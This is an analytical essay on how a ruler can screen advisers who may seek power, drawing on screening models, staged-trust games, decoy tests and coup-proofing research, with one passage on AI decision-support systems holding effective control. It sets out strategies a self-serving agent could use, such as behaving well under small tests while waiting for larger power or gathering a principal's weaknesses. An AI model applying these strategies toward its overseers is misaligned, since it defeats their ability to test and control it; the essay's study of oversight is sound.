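In *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976), Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz explained how insurers can sort customers by risk by offering them a choice between a cheap policy with partial cover and an expensive one with full cover. This works because extra cover is worth more to customers who expect to claim.

A ruler who announces how she will treat each kind of request is screening her advisers, as insurers screen their customers. An adviser who makes a request unprompted is signalling, as the students do in Spence's model, and he has to guess how the ruler will take it.

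In either case, the request screen works only if authority, compared with information, is worth more to the self-serving adviser than to the aligned one. The following numbers, invented for illustration, satisfy this condition.

| | Self-serving adviser | Aligned adviser |
|---|---|---|
| What authority is worth to him | 10 | 3 |
| What information is worth to him | 4 | 5 |
| What the ruler gains by informing him | −4 | 6 |

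The ruler also loses 20 if a self-serving adviser gets authority. She believes 70 per cent of advisers are aligned. Each adviser makes one request, and if she refuses it, neither she nor the adviser gains or loses anything.

Suppose she grants every request for information, and grants requests for authority with probability p. A self-serving adviser asks for authority if 10p is greater than 4, which means p is above 0.4. An aligned adviser asks for information if 3p is less than 5, which is always true because p is at most 1. She can therefore tell the two apart with any p above 0.4.

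That range shrinks if aligned advisers care more about authority. If authority were worth 12 to them, they would ask for information only while p was below about 0.42, and the ruler would have to choose a probability between 0.40 and 0.42. If it were worth 15, they would start asking for authority at 0.33, a lower probability than self-serving advisers would need. Between 0.33 and 0.40, everyone who asked for authority would be aligned, so a ruler who took such requests as a sign of bad intentions would be wrong.

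### What it costs to tell them apart

The simplest rule is to refuse all requests for authority. Both kinds of adviser then ask for information, since asking for anything else gets them nothing. The ruler's expected gain is:

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.0

She has avoided the loss of 20 but learned nothing about her advisers. An adviser who asks her for information is still 70 per cent likely to be aligned.

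To learn more, she has to make it worth a self-serving adviser's while to ask for authority. If she grants half of such requests, he expects 5 from asking for authority and 4 from asking for information, so he reveals himself. Her expected gain falls to:

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 20 = 1.2

Lowering the probability to just above 0.4 raises this only to about 1.8. To keep a self-serving adviser away from her information, she must offer him something he values at more than 4. Giving him authority lowers her payoff by 20 and raises his by 10, so she loses 2 for every 1 he gains. Tempting him with authority therefore lowers her payoff by at least 8, while letting him have the information lowers it by only 4.

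A limited mandate can be cheaper. Suppose she offers the right to license market stalls in one town for a year. The mandate is worth 5 to a self-serving adviser and costs her 3 if he holds it, and an aligned adviser would still rather have the information. The self-serving adviser asks for the mandate, and she expects:

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 3 = 3.3

The improvement on 3.0 is small because she has only replaced a loss of 4 with a loss of 3, in three cases out of ten. If she could read minds, she would inform the aligned advisers, give the others nothing and expect 4.2. She could get closer to 4.2 by finding something self-serving people badly want that does her little harm, such as a title or a seat near hers at ceremonies.

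She also has to limit the damage that a mandate can do without making it worthless to its holder. Thereze and Vaidya (2026), in *Delegated Contracting*, study a related problem, in which an organisation buys from a supplier through a division that knows how useful the purchase is but likes to overspend. They find that the organisation should let the division negotiate freely under a cap on expected spending. Under further assumptions about the supplier's costs, it can simply set a maximum price for each quantity. But the organisation in their model knows that the division likes to overspend and can observe the contracts it signs, so it need not worry about secret deals. If the ruler can't see the bribes that stallholders pay for their licences, she may lose far more than 3 from the mandate.

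Rothschild and Stiglitz's insurers separate their customers in another way, by making the cheap policy unattractive to the customers they want to keep out. The careful driver is worse off as a result, since he ends up only partly insured. The ruler could do something similar by inspecting how advisers use her information. Suppose inspection lowers her payoff by 1 for each adviser she informs. It also lowers the value of information to an aligned adviser from 5 to 4, because of the paperwork, and to a self-serving one from 4 to −1, because he is likely to get caught. The self-serving adviser then asks for nothing, and she expects 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, slightly more than with the mandate.

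But the ruler also has to inspect honest advisers, so if fewer than one in five advisers were self-serving, she would do better to inform everyone without inspecting. Rothschild and Stiglitz found a similar problem in insurance. When there are few high-risk customers, customers can prefer a single policy for everyone to the pair of policies that would have sorted them by risk, and the market may have no stable outcome.

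### Keeping a promise to someone who has exposed himself

The figure of 3.3 assumes that the ruler hands over the mandate when an adviser asks for it. But once he asks, she knows that he is self-serving, and she could save 3 by refusing. A self-serving adviser can foresee this, so unless something binds the ruler to her offer, he will ask for information like everyone else, and her expected gain will return to 3.0.

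Her promise must also cover what happens afterwards. Suppose she honours the mandate but never promotes anyone who has asked for one, so a self-serving adviser who asks loses 2 in future favours. He will now reveal himself only for a mandate worth more than 6 to him. If the harm to her grows in proportion to the mandate's value to him, that mandate harms her by more than 3.6. Once he would lose more than about 2.7 by revealing himself, any mandate big enough to tempt him does her more harm than giving him the information. Aghion and Tirole note that research on the "ratchet effect" finds a similar disadvantage in being well informed. The effect takes its name from workers who hide how much they can produce because their employer would respond by raising their targets.

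*Waiting For Fake News* (Boleslavsky, 2023) shows in a different setting why a principal may gain by promising to act against her own later judgement. A prosecutor is deciding whether to charge a suspect. Given only the circumstantial evidence so far, she would drop the case, while the police officer would press charges. They would agree if they knew the truth, so both are willing to wait a while for direct evidence. The officer knows no more about the suspect than she does, but he may be able to fabricate evidence that she can't tell from the real thing.

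Suppose the prosecutor plans to believe any evidence that arrives by Friday and to drop the case if none does. A dishonest officer will wait until Friday to fabricate evidence, because he also wants to know the truth and real evidence might still turn up. But then the prosecutor has good reason to doubt evidence that arrives on Friday, so the officer does better to fabricate it on Thursday. The same reasoning makes Thursday's evidence suspect. In equilibrium, there is a period before the deadline during which the officer may fabricate evidence and the prosecutor may give up at any time. Both do only as well as if the search had ended when that period began.

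If she could commit to accepting whatever evidence arrives on Friday, he would have no reason to hurry. She would sometimes charge a suspect on fabricated evidence, but real evidence would have as much time as possible to appear. Boleslavsky finds that she gains from this commitment if manipulative officers are not too common. She can sometimes also gain by letting the officer make the whole decision. She then gives him authority because he could otherwise harm her evidence, even though he has no special knowledge.

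The ruler can make her offer believable by granting the mandate in a charter that she cannot revoke during its term. She can also rely on her reputation. Aghion and Tirole point out that a superior who deals with subordinates repeatedly can become known for not interfering in matters of little consequence to her. The market stalls are a good case for relying on reputation, because breaking her word would save her only 3 and might lose her the trust of every later adviser.

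A ruler who refuses everyone who asks for office makes no promises that she might want to break. But once her policy is known, ambitious people will stop asking for office and wait for her to urge them to take it. Members of the British House of Commons still perform this feigned reluctance when they drag a newly elected Speaker to the chair. If the policy lasts long enough, the only people who openly ask for authority may be those too frank to hide that they want it.

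### Why an aligned adviser may ask for authority

So far, each kind of adviser has made only one kind of request. In practice, some aligned advisers will ask for authority and some self-serving ones will ask for information. Suppose that, of 100 advisers, 70 are aligned and 30 are self-serving, and that 20 per cent of the aligned advisers and 80 per cent of the self-serving ones ask for authority, while the rest ask for information. Then 14 aligned advisers and 24 self-serving ones will ask the ruler for authority, so 63 per cent of those asking for authority are self-serving. The other 56 aligned advisers and 6 self-serving ones will ask for information, so only 10 per cent of that group are self-serving.

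These requests are strong evidence, but a ruler who refuses all 38 requests for authority turns away 14 people who share her goals. The evidence also weakens when circumstances change, as the next table shows.

| | Aligned advisers who ask for authority | Self-serving advisers who ask for authority | Self-serving share of those asking for authority | Self-serving share of those asking for information |
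|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 20% | 80% | 63% | 10% |
| Emergency | 60% | 80% | 36% | 18% |
| Self-serving advisers imitate aligned ones | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |

An emergency gives aligned advisers a good reason to want authority. If the river is rising and a messenger needs two days to reach the capital, an adviser at the dyke must be able to order an evacuation himself. Aghion and Tirole list urgency among the conditions that give subordinates real authority, since a superior in a hurry can't investigate. Their example is the outside members of a thesis jury, who get involved only when the finished thesis arrives and by then usually have to accept it. When an adviser asks for authority in advance, the superior can at least see that it is being transferred.

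The ruler's decision also depends on how much she could gain. If she gains G by giving an aligned adviser authority, she should grant requests made in ordinary times only if 14G is greater than 24 × 20, which requires G to be above about 34. In an emergency, 42 of the requests come from aligned advisers, so G only needs to exceed about 11. She may therefore be right to refuse a request in a quiet year and grant the same request during a flood.

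Aligned advisers may also want authority because needing approval can make their advice worse. Hoffman describes this problem among large donors in *GiveWell*, a series of blog posts about the charity evaluator. He had worked for a year at GiveWell and the Open Philanthropy Project, which advised Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. He argued that if the foundation judged each recommendation on its merits, the advisers would propose the best grants they thought they could get approved, rather than the ones they thought best, and would get into the habit of trying to persuade. He compared the foundation to a car owner who knows nothing about cars but stands over the mechanic, and who may catch outright fraud but is unlikely to get a better repair.

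Hoffman proposed that the donors state explicitly how far they trusted their advisers. They could hire the advisers as staff, give them money unconditionally, or keep the money and spend it some other way, and they could divide their fortune among these options. Aligned advisers in that position might well ask for full control of part of the money, and a donor using the request screen would count that against them. Hoffman also argues that donors might resist such a request even when it is justified, because advisers respond eagerly to everything donors ask while the donors hold the money, and donors can mistake this for influence over results. The posts are one former employee's argument and do not measure how much worse the grants became.

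A biased adviser's request for authority can still serve the ruler's interests, as it does with the adviser who watches the river. With a bias of 0.1, he and the ruler both do better when he decides than when he only advises. If she takes his request for control of the dykes as proof of bad faith, she will keep an arrangement that is worse for both. The request screen is better at finding advisers who would do real damage with authority than those who would use it a little differently.

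### When information is the more dangerous thing to give

A request for information is safe only if the adviser can't use the information to gain power. But an adviser whom the ruler cannot check has real authority, whatever his title. Suppose that a self-serving adviser, once informed, has probability q of ending up in effective control. Information is then worth 4 + 10q to him. The mandate was worth 5, so if q is above one in ten, he will ask for information instead.

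The ruler expects to lose 4 + 20q by informing him. When q exceeds one half, his expected damage exceeds her total gain from the aligned advisers, and she would do better to inform nobody. She may also notice the danger late. If an adviser asks for the governorship, she knows what he would control, but an adviser who asks only for the reports may become indispensable before either of them has mentioned power.

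Someone may even gain real authority without asking for anything. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that this can happen in companies that use commercial AI systems to support their decisions. When a system proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them, managers may keep the formal right to sign off while losing effective control. The vendor has already limited what the system will recommend by training it in ways that business customers can't undo. Park compared an openly available model before and after this kind of training, and found that the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. Park's evidence about other companies' models is less direct, because outsiders can't compare them with their untrained versions.

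The ruler can reduce the danger by looking at what an adviser wants to know. Some of his questions concern facts that bear on the decision, such as harvests or the state of the dykes. Others concern her aims, for example whether she prefers a fuller treasury or a quieter province. He may also ask about her weaknesses, such as where the garrison is thin, whom she owes money, or which of his reports she checks.

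Facts are the most useful thing to share with an aligned adviser, and usually the least dangerous. He also needs to know the agent's aims in order to serve them, but a self-serving adviser can use that knowledge to present his own plans in terms she will like. The timing of the question may help her tell the two apart, since an adviser who means to serve her aims has to ask about them before he settles on a recommendation. One who asks only after she has turned him down may be looking for a better argument for the same plan.

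Information about a ruler's weaknesses is mostly useful to someone who means to exploit them. But a physician has to ask about her health, and an officer planning her defence has to know where the garrison is thin. So she should consider whether the adviser could do his job without the answer. If a man responsible for grain prices asks which of her ministers are in debt, he should have to explain why he needs to know.

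Separating these kinds of information can be worth more than the mandate was. To continue the illustration, suppose that the facts are worth 3 to an aligned adviser and her aims 2, while her weaknesses are worth nothing to him. To a self-serving adviser, the facts and her aims are worth 1 each and her weaknesses 2. Of the 4 she loses by informing a self-serving adviser, 3 come from what he learns about her weaknesses. If she answers questions about facts and aims and refuses the rest, she expects:

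0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 1 = 3.9

This is more than she got from the mandate or from inspections, and she doesn't have to make a promise that she would later regret. It is harder to do at a real court than in theory, because a garrison report that informs an adviser about the province also shows him where she is weak. An adviser can also combine several answers that she gave freely to work out one that she would have refused him.

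Questions also tell her less if someone has taught the adviser to ask them, as when a courtier's tutor has told him that rulers like to be asked. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes text for the documents in which AI companies set out how their systems should behave. The text describes the system as an adviser rather than a decision-maker, and says that it will often be important to ask clarifying questions before giving advice. This is sensible guidance, but a system trained on it would presumably ask such questions whatever its other tendencies were.

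### Who seeks office

The claim that power attracts the wrong people goes back at least to Plato. In Book I of the *Republic*, Thrasymachus argues that rulers govern for their own advantage. Socrates replies that good men will not rule for money or honour, but only to avoid a penalty, the worst of which is being ruled by someone worse. In a city of good men, he says, people would compete to avoid office as they now compete to win it.

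Plato argues for this but gives no evidence. His argument also implies that good people will want office when they see a worse candidate about to get it, so a ruler surrounded by scoundrels should expect her honest advisers to start asking for power too.

Economists have since tested whether dishonest people are more drawn to public office. For *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked university students in Bangalore, India, to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, paying more for higher numbers. Honest students' totals would average about 147 and exceed 173 only about 1% of the time, but around a third of the students claimed totals that high. Nobody could prove any particular student had lied, but those who reported higher totals were, on average, more likely to have done so.

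Students who reported above-median die totals were about 6 per cent more likely to want a government job. Students who behaved more generously in other tasks were less likely to want one. Hanna and Wang gave the same die task to government nurses to check that it measured something relevant. Nurses who reported higher totals were more likely to be fraudulently absent from work.

The results fit the old suspicion, but wanting a government job is weak evidence that any one person is dishonest. If 30 per cent of students are dishonest, and 56 per cent of dishonest students and 50 per cent of honest ones want such a job, then learning that a student wants one raises the probability that he is dishonest from 30 to about 32 per cent. Many students also want government work for its security, which has little to do with power.

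*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), by Sebastian Barfort and co-authors, found the opposite pattern in Denmark. They asked more than 800 students to guess the roll of a die, keep the guess to themselves, and report after each roll whether they had been right. Students who cheated more were less interested in public service. They cared more about money and preferred private-sector jobs, which paid better. The paper concluded that raising public salaries in Denmark would attract more dishonest candidates.

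The two findings are compatible if authority is worth different amounts in the two countries. A dishonest graduate can expect to make more from a government post in India, where he may be able to collect bribes, than from one in Denmark, where he probably can't. Under the request screen, wanting authority therefore counts against a candidate in India, where it is worth relatively more to self-serving people, and may count in his favour in Denmark. *Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector* (2019), by the same team, used dice games with students in ten countries and found that dishonest students were more drawn to public service in the more corrupt countries.

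Widespread corruption doesn't always attract dishonest people to public service. *Self-Selection into Public Service When Corruption Is Widespread* (Jordan Gans-Morse and colleagues, 2021) found that students in Russia, where corruption is widespread, were less willing to cheat or bribe in experimental games if they wanted public-sector careers. Jobs with a lot of power don't always attract worse people either. *Trust the Police?* (Guido Friebel, Michael Kosfeld and Gerd Thielmann, 2019) found that applicants to the German police were more trustworthy in an experimental game than people of similar background who had not applied. The applicants were also more willing to punish people who failed to cooperate, which could make them more useful or more dangerous as police officers.

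Most of these studies used students and small sums, and none observed people asking a ruler for power. Two field experiments come closer, because they changed how recruiters described real positions and followed the people who took them. For *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), Nava Ashraf and colleagues advertised a new health job in Zambia either as a career opportunity or as a chance to serve the community. The career advertisement attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average. But its most capable applicants were as public-spirited as those who answered the other advertisement, and recruiters hired from among the most capable. The staff hired through the career advertisement did better work, and child malnutrition in their areas fell by 25 per cent.

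In *Good Politicians* (2025), Saad Gulzar and Muhammad Yasir Khan report encouraging villagers in Pakistan to stand for local office. They told some that office would let them help others, and some that it would bring them respect and status. Those who heard about helping others were more likely to stand and to win, and local policy afterwards came closer to what citizens wanted. The way people describe an office when they offer it therefore partly determines what a candidate's interest in it reveals.

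## Testing trust with small grants of power

A ruler who can't judge an adviser by what he asks for can give him a little power and watch what he does with it. If he runs the market stalls honestly for a year, she might put him in charge of the grain tax, and later the province. This catches advisers who steal whatever they can. But a self-serving adviser who plans ahead will run the stalls honestly because he wants the province.

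### Building credit and spending it

Joel Sobel modelled this kind of adviser in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). In his model, a power holder repeatedly relies on the same adviser, on matters of varying importance. She does not know whether he is a friend who shares her aims or an enemy who wants the opposite. After each decision she finds out whether he told the truth. A single lie permanently exposes an enemy, so he has to choose carefully when to tell it.

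A simplified version shows how he chooses. There will be two attacks, each through one of two equally likely mountain passes. The adviser knows which pass the invader will use, and the ruler divides her troops between them. Her loss from each attack is the square of the share she sends to the wrong pass, multiplied by the attack's importance. An enemy adviser gains whatever she loses. She thinks the adviser is 70 per cent likely to be a friend, who would always tell the truth.

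An enemy lies at the second attack because he no longer needs his reputation. If the ruler still trusts him at 70 per cent, she sends 70 per cent of her troops to the pass he names, and he gains 0.49 times the importance of the attack. If he has already exposed himself by lying, she splits her troops evenly and he gains only 0.25 times the importance. At the first attack, he therefore weighs the gain from lying against this later loss.

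| Importance of the second attack, compared with the first | How often an enemy lies at the first attack | Ruler's trust after a truthful report |
|---|---|---|
| Half | Always | 100% |
| Equal | 74% | 90% |
| Twice | 40% | 79% |
| Five times | Never | 70% |

If the second attack matters more than about 4.2 times as much as the first, an enemy adviser always tells the truth about the first. The ruler benefits because she sends her troops to the right place whether her adviser is loyal or an enemy. But she learns nothing about his loyalty, and she enters the more important battle with the same 30 per cent chance of betrayal.

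In this model, a friend is never wrong, so one false report proves bad intentions. Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque (1992) studied advisers whose information is sometimes mistaken. An enemy can then lie occasionally and pass the lie off as an error, losing only some of his credibility each time.

### The arithmetic of a single betrayal

Consider an adviser whose only reward is what he can steal, once, before the ruler dismisses him. He has a discount factor of 0.9, which means that a coin in the next round is worth 0.9 of a coin to him now. The office she uses as a test would let him steal 1, and the office he hopes for would let him steal 10. If he thinks he has a chance p of getting the larger office next round, waiting is worth:

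0.9 × 10 × p = 9p

He passes the test if 9p is greater than 1, which means he thinks his chance of getting the larger grant is above about 11 per cent. This threshold assumes he gets nothing if she passes him over. If he would keep the small office, he could still rob it a round later, so he would pass the test as long as he thought his chance of getting the larger grant was above about 1.2 per cent.

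Repeating the test may not help. Suppose the ruler assumes that a self-serving adviser has a 50% chance of stealing each year. Each honest year then doubles the odds that her adviser is aligned, and ten honest years raise them from 7:3 to more than 2,000:1. But a self-serving adviser who had decided to wait for the province would also have been honest in all ten years. The years are therefore not independent evidence, and the odds should still be 7:3.

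She could instead raise the stakes by a constant factor every round. If the adviser can steal s now or s(1 + g) next round, he prefers to steal now only if 0.9(1 + g) is less than 1, so g must be below about 11 per cent a round. At that rate, the stakes take about 22 rounds to grow tenfold.

The table shows how these figures change if the adviser is less patient, has a one in five chance each round of losing his post whatever he does, or receives pay for honest service equal to 5 per cent of what he could steal.

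| | Passes the test if promotion is likelier than | Steals early if stakes grow by less than | Rounds to raise stakes tenfold at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.9 | 11.1% | 11.1% | About 22 |
| Discount factor 0.5 | 20.0% | 100% | About 3 |
| One in five chance of replacement | 13.9% | 38.9% | About 7 |
| Pay of 5% | 10.6% | 5.6% | About 43 |

Impatient advisers are the easiest to expose. Regularly replacing advisers makes patient ones act more like impatient ones, but it also gives an aligned adviser less reason to learn the province well.

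Paying a self-serving adviser makes him harder to expose but also less dangerous, because he loses the pay if he steals. If his discount factor is 0.9, receiving a tenth of what he could steal every round, indefinitely, is worth as much to him as the theft. He then has no reason to steal while the stakes stay level, though his intentions haven't changed. If he also has a one in five chance of being replaced each round, the ruler must pay him 28 per cent of what he could steal to deter him. Replacing advisers more often therefore exposes dishonest ones sooner but makes it more expensive to keep them honest.

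A deadline can also make early good conduct uninformative. In Boleslavsky's model of the prosecutor and the police officer, a dishonest officer fabricates nothing in the first part of the search, so a clean record during that period is no evidence of honesty. An officer who reaches the final deadline without producing any evidence must be honest, but the prosecutor drops the case at that point, so learning this doesn't help her with it.

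### Raising the stakes slowly

The economist Joel Watson asked whether two partners, each unsure of the other, could build trust by gradually raising the stakes. In the model in *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), the partners set the stakes together, but each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray. Watson returned to the question in *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002). His main result was that two trustworthy partners can always establish lasting cooperation if they start small enough, however rare trustworthy partners are. Small early stakes limit the loss from a bad partner, while the gains from a good one come later, at full stakes.

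*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) adapts this to a principal who sets the stakes alone and an agent whose motives she can't see. If the agent cooperates, both earn an amount proportional to the stake. If he betrays her, he takes a larger sum at once, she suffers a loss, and the relationship ends. A "good" agent would gain less by betrayal than by cooperating indefinitely at a constant stake, while a "bad" one would gain more and so will betray her sooner or later.

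In the paper's numerical example, the discount factor is about 0.9 and 38 per cent of agents are good. Cooperating indefinitely at a constant stake is worth about 10.5 times one round's earnings, while betrayal is worth between 11.5 and 30 times one round's earnings to the bad agents. The principal could raise the stakes so slowly that every bad agent betrays her in the first round, or so fast that every bad agent waits until the stakes reach their maximum in round 30. She would prefer the slow schedule if betrayal harmed her more than it benefited any agent. If it harmed her less than it benefited even the least tempted bad agent, she would prefer the fast schedule, because she would first get 29 rounds of cooperation from the bad agents.

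But she won't want to follow either schedule. Under the slow schedule, any agent who cooperates in the first round must be good, so she has no reason to keep the stakes low for another 28 rounds and will jump to the maximum. Bad agents who foresee this jump won't betray her in the first round. Under the fast schedule, she knows in round 30 that the bad agents are about to betray her, so she would rather repeat round 29.

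Hua and Watson therefore looked for schedules that she would never want to speed up or stall. In these schedules, the stakes start small and rise gradually, reaching their maximum only after the last bad agent has left. The agents with the most to gain from betrayal leave first. In the example, the stakes rise by about 7 per cent a round at first and by less than 1 per cent near the end. The rise has to slow because the remaining bad agents gain less from betrayal, so the earnings from another round of cooperation give them more reason to wait.

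The principal should start with lower stakes when good agents are rarer. Hua and Watson derive a formula for the starting stake in a version of the model with very short rounds. With a discount rate of 10 per cent a year and a loss from betrayal equal to the principal's gain from a year of cooperation, she should start at about 30 per cent of the maximum if a third of agents are good, and at about 17 per cent if a fifth are. The stakes also take longer to reach their maximum in the second case. Hua and Watson note that venture capitalists similarly invest in stages.

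These results depend on the principal noticing a betrayal at once and being able to choose any stake. If she could only offer everything or nothing, there would be no cooperation when good agents were rare enough. A ruler can put an adviser in charge of one market and add others later, but she can't give him a tenth of the command of a garrison. An adviser who can hide small thefts can keep gaining power through every stage of the schedule while stealing at each one.

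### When an aligned adviser hides what he knows

So far, the aligned adviser has told the truth. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that such an adviser may have a reason not to. In Morris's example, a social scientist who is not racist has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her later advice. So she may recommend a policy she thinks is wrong, even if she cares only about getting good policies adopted.

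The river adviser could face the same problem. Suppose he has no brothers in the quarry business, but the ruler thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the quarry is paying him. Each year he judges whether a flood is coming, and is right three times out of four. He then reports to the ruler, who decides how much to spend on the dykes. An adviser paid by the quarry wants her to spend as much as possible. If he cares equally about this year's spending and next year's, he always warns of a flood.

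An aligned adviser who warns of a flood loses some of the ruler's trust even if the flood comes. Advisers paid by the quarry always warn of a flood, while aligned advisers predict only three in four real floods, so a correct warning lowers her trust in him from 70 to about 64 per cent. A false alarm lowers it to about 37 per cent. If he says the river will stay low, she trusts him completely, whether or not he is right, because no adviser paid by the quarry would say that.

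With these figures, an aligned adviser will still report honestly unless next year's decision matters more than about 21 times as much as this year's. Beyond that, he begins to hide some of his warnings so that the ruler will believe him next year. Warnings then make her even more suspicious, so advisers in the quarry's pay also have less reason to give them. Morris proves that if the later decision matters enough, the ruler learns nothing about the river or the adviser from the first conversation.

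A small test before a large grant creates the conditions for this loss of information. Morris notes that the loss is certain only when the current decision is relatively unimportant, so the immediate harm is limited. That doesn't help a ruler who used an unimportant decision to find out whom to trust with an important one.

Even so, she may be better off watching her advisers than ignoring their records. Morris separates three effects of judging advisers on what they say. Self-serving advisers may give less biased advice to protect their reputations, and the ruler may learn who they are, but aligned advisers may hide what they know. Any of the three can outweigh the others. If she values honest advice more than learning whom to trust, she can have someone else make the later decision without seeing the adviser's earlier advice.

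Morris's result also depends on the ruler knowing which way a self-serving adviser would lean. In Sobel's model, an enemy might name either pass, so a friend doesn't look suspicious for naming one. The problem can also disappear if the adviser's information is perfect or if he can later prove what he knew. The ruler should therefore test advisers on questions where she can later check their evidence, for example by asking for dated readings of the river's height as well as a forecast.

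She could also let the adviser set the budget himself. An aligned adviser who cared enough about his reputation could then spend so little on the dykes that nobody in the quarry's pay would copy him. This would prove his loyalty but leave the dykes too low.

### Experiments on gradual trust and visible control

Laboratory studies suggest that people use small stakes to build trust. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) had pairs of people play a prisoner's dilemma twice. In this game, each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both betray. When players could choose how to divide the stakes between the rounds, they learned to put less in the first, which helped them cooperate. If the stakes in the second round had been too much larger than in the first, players would have had a reason to cooperate once and then betray.

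Hua and Watson report that Melis Kartal, Wieland Müller and James Tremewan (2019) ran a longer partnership game. When players had the option of starting small, they used it and built trust, even when untrustworthy partners were a serious concern. In *One Step at a Time* (2020), Maoliang Ye and colleagues assigned groups to a joint project that paid off only if every member contributed. Some groups faced high stakes from the start, some began with low stakes that jumped after a few rounds, and some had stakes that rose gradually. The groups whose stakes rose gradually coordinated best once the stakes were high.

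These experiments don't show that gradual tests expose a patient enemy. Nobody in Ye's experiment could gain by letting the group down, so its members only had to become confident in one another. Players in the other two games could gain by betrayal, but only modest sums, and they had not spent years working towards a prize.

A test can also change how an adviser behaves by showing him that the ruler distrusts him. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave one player, the agent, 120 points. He could transfer any number of them to another player, the principal, who received double the amount. The principal first chose whether to leave the agent free or require a minimum transfer of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group. Agents said in advance how much they would transfer in each case.

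| Minimum available to the principal | Average transfer if she imposed it | Average transfer if she left him free |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 17.4 |

The lower minimums forced selfish agents to give a little, but the principal lost more than that because the other agents gave less. Only the highest minimum left the principal better off. Many agents said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. When the experimenters imposed a minimum of 10, agents gave more than when the principal had chosen it.

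Later evidence suggests that control usually does less harm than this. In *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated four times the treatments with minimums of 5 and 10, with 476 participants in all. Control again reduced goodwill, but usually not by enough to make it backfire. In *Legitimacy of Control* (2011), Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic found that control did less harm when it was not aimed at one particular agent, or when it protected something that already belonged to the principal. A ruler who audits every official can therefore expect less resentment than one who audits only the official she suspects.

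### Which tests tell advisers apart

If a self-serving adviser can betray the ruler only once, he will do so during the test only if he expects to gain more than by waiting for the real grant. This requires the stake in the test, as a share of the stake in the real grant, to be greater than his chance of promotion multiplied by his discount factor (the value he places on a later gain relative to the same gain now). The ruler can therefore make the test more likely to expose him by raising its stake or by promoting fewer of the people who pass.

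Both lead to large losses. Suppose she tests 100 advisers, 30 of them self-serving, for an office in which a thief could take 10. She loses whatever a thief takes, the discount factor is 0.9, and advisers she doesn't promote have to leave. If she promotes everyone who passes, the stake in the test has to be just above 9. She then loses about 270 to thieves, which is little better than the 300 she would lose by giving everyone the real office without a test. If she promotes half of those who pass, the stake only has to be just above 4.5 and she loses about 135, but she turns away 35 aligned advisers.

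She can avoid much of this cost if the adviser can't tell a test from the real thing. Suppose he carries chests to the garrison. Some hold silver worth 10 to a thief, and the rest are decoys filled with lead under a layer of coins. He can't tell them apart, and no later chest will look more valuable, so he gains nothing by waiting. If half the chests are decoys, a self-serving courier costs the ruler 5 on average before she catches him. If nine in ten are decoys, he costs her 1, but an aligned courier spends most of his time carrying decoys.

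Decoys may also deter a self-serving courier from stealing without revealing that he is self-serving. Suppose the silver in a real chest is worth 20 to him and the pay from keeping his job is worth 10 in total. He will stay honest as long as he believes that more than half the chests are decoys, but his clean record does not show what he would do if he learned that the tests had stopped.

A courier who opens a chest and finds lead learns that the ruler has been testing him. The ruler can reduce the offence by announcing that every courier sometimes carries decoys, while keeping secret which chests they are. But she can't build a decoy province, so for her largest offices she has to either risk real power or rely on smaller tests that a patient enemy would also pass.

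## When shared power can be turned against the giver

A ruler can dismiss an adviser who robs a province. But if the adviser also commands the garrison there, he may be able to overthrow her, and then she can no longer punish him. The qualities that make him worth appointing, such as skill in war or good informants, also improve his chances of overthrowing her.

### The price of loyalty

Suppose that ruling is worth 100 to a general, and that a failed attempt to seize power would cost him 25. If he would succeed with probability s, an attempt is worth:

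100s − 25(1 − s) = 125s − 25

A general would gain 100 from a successful rebellion and lose 25 from a failed one. If his chance of success is 20 per cent, his expected gain is 20 − 20 = 0, so he needs no reward to stay loyal. If it is 40 per cent, his expected gain is 40 − 15 = 25, so the ruler must give him at least 25 in pay, land or influence that he receives only if he doesn't rebel. The loyalty condition is that staying loyal must be worth at least as much to the adviser as trying to take over.

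Competence therefore makes an adviser both more useful and more expensive to keep loyal. A general who can defeat an invading army can probably also defeat the palace guard. The ruler can reduce the bribe he needs by punishing failed coups more harshly. If he would lose 50 in a failed coup, the second general needs a bribe of only 10. She can also give him fewer troops. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), by Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev, models a ruler who appoints the most competent general and keeps him in check by underfunding him. If this cuts his chance of a successful coup to 20 per cent, he needs no bribe, but he also has fewer troops to stop the invaders.

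An aligned general doesn't want the throne, so he would stay loyal without being paid. But if the ruler can't tell him from the others, she has to pay him too. With ten generals who would each have a 40 per cent chance of succeeding in a rebellion, she pays 250, even if seven of them would never have rebelled.

### What a well-informed vizier can sell

In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin describe how advisers can endanger a ruler even if they don't want to rule themselves. An outside enemy who wants the throne offers the vizier a reward for his help. A competent vizier is better at judging which enemies are strong enough to win, so he knows when betrayal will earn him the reward. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) includes a more general version of this game.

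The ruler first chooses how competent an adviser to appoint. An enemy then appears, and the ruler can't see whether she is vulnerable or safe. The adviser receives a signal that is right with a probability equal to his competence, and learns what the enemy would pay him. He then tells the ruler either that she is vulnerable or that she is safe. If he says she is vulnerable, she takes costly precautions. She falls only if she is vulnerable and has taken no precautions.

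The winner later finds out what signal the adviser received. If the ruler survives, she pays him a wage for an honest report or punishes him for a false one. If the enemy wins, the adviser gets his reward. He has no reason to lie when his signal indicates that she is safe, but when it indicates danger, he can betray her by telling her all is well.

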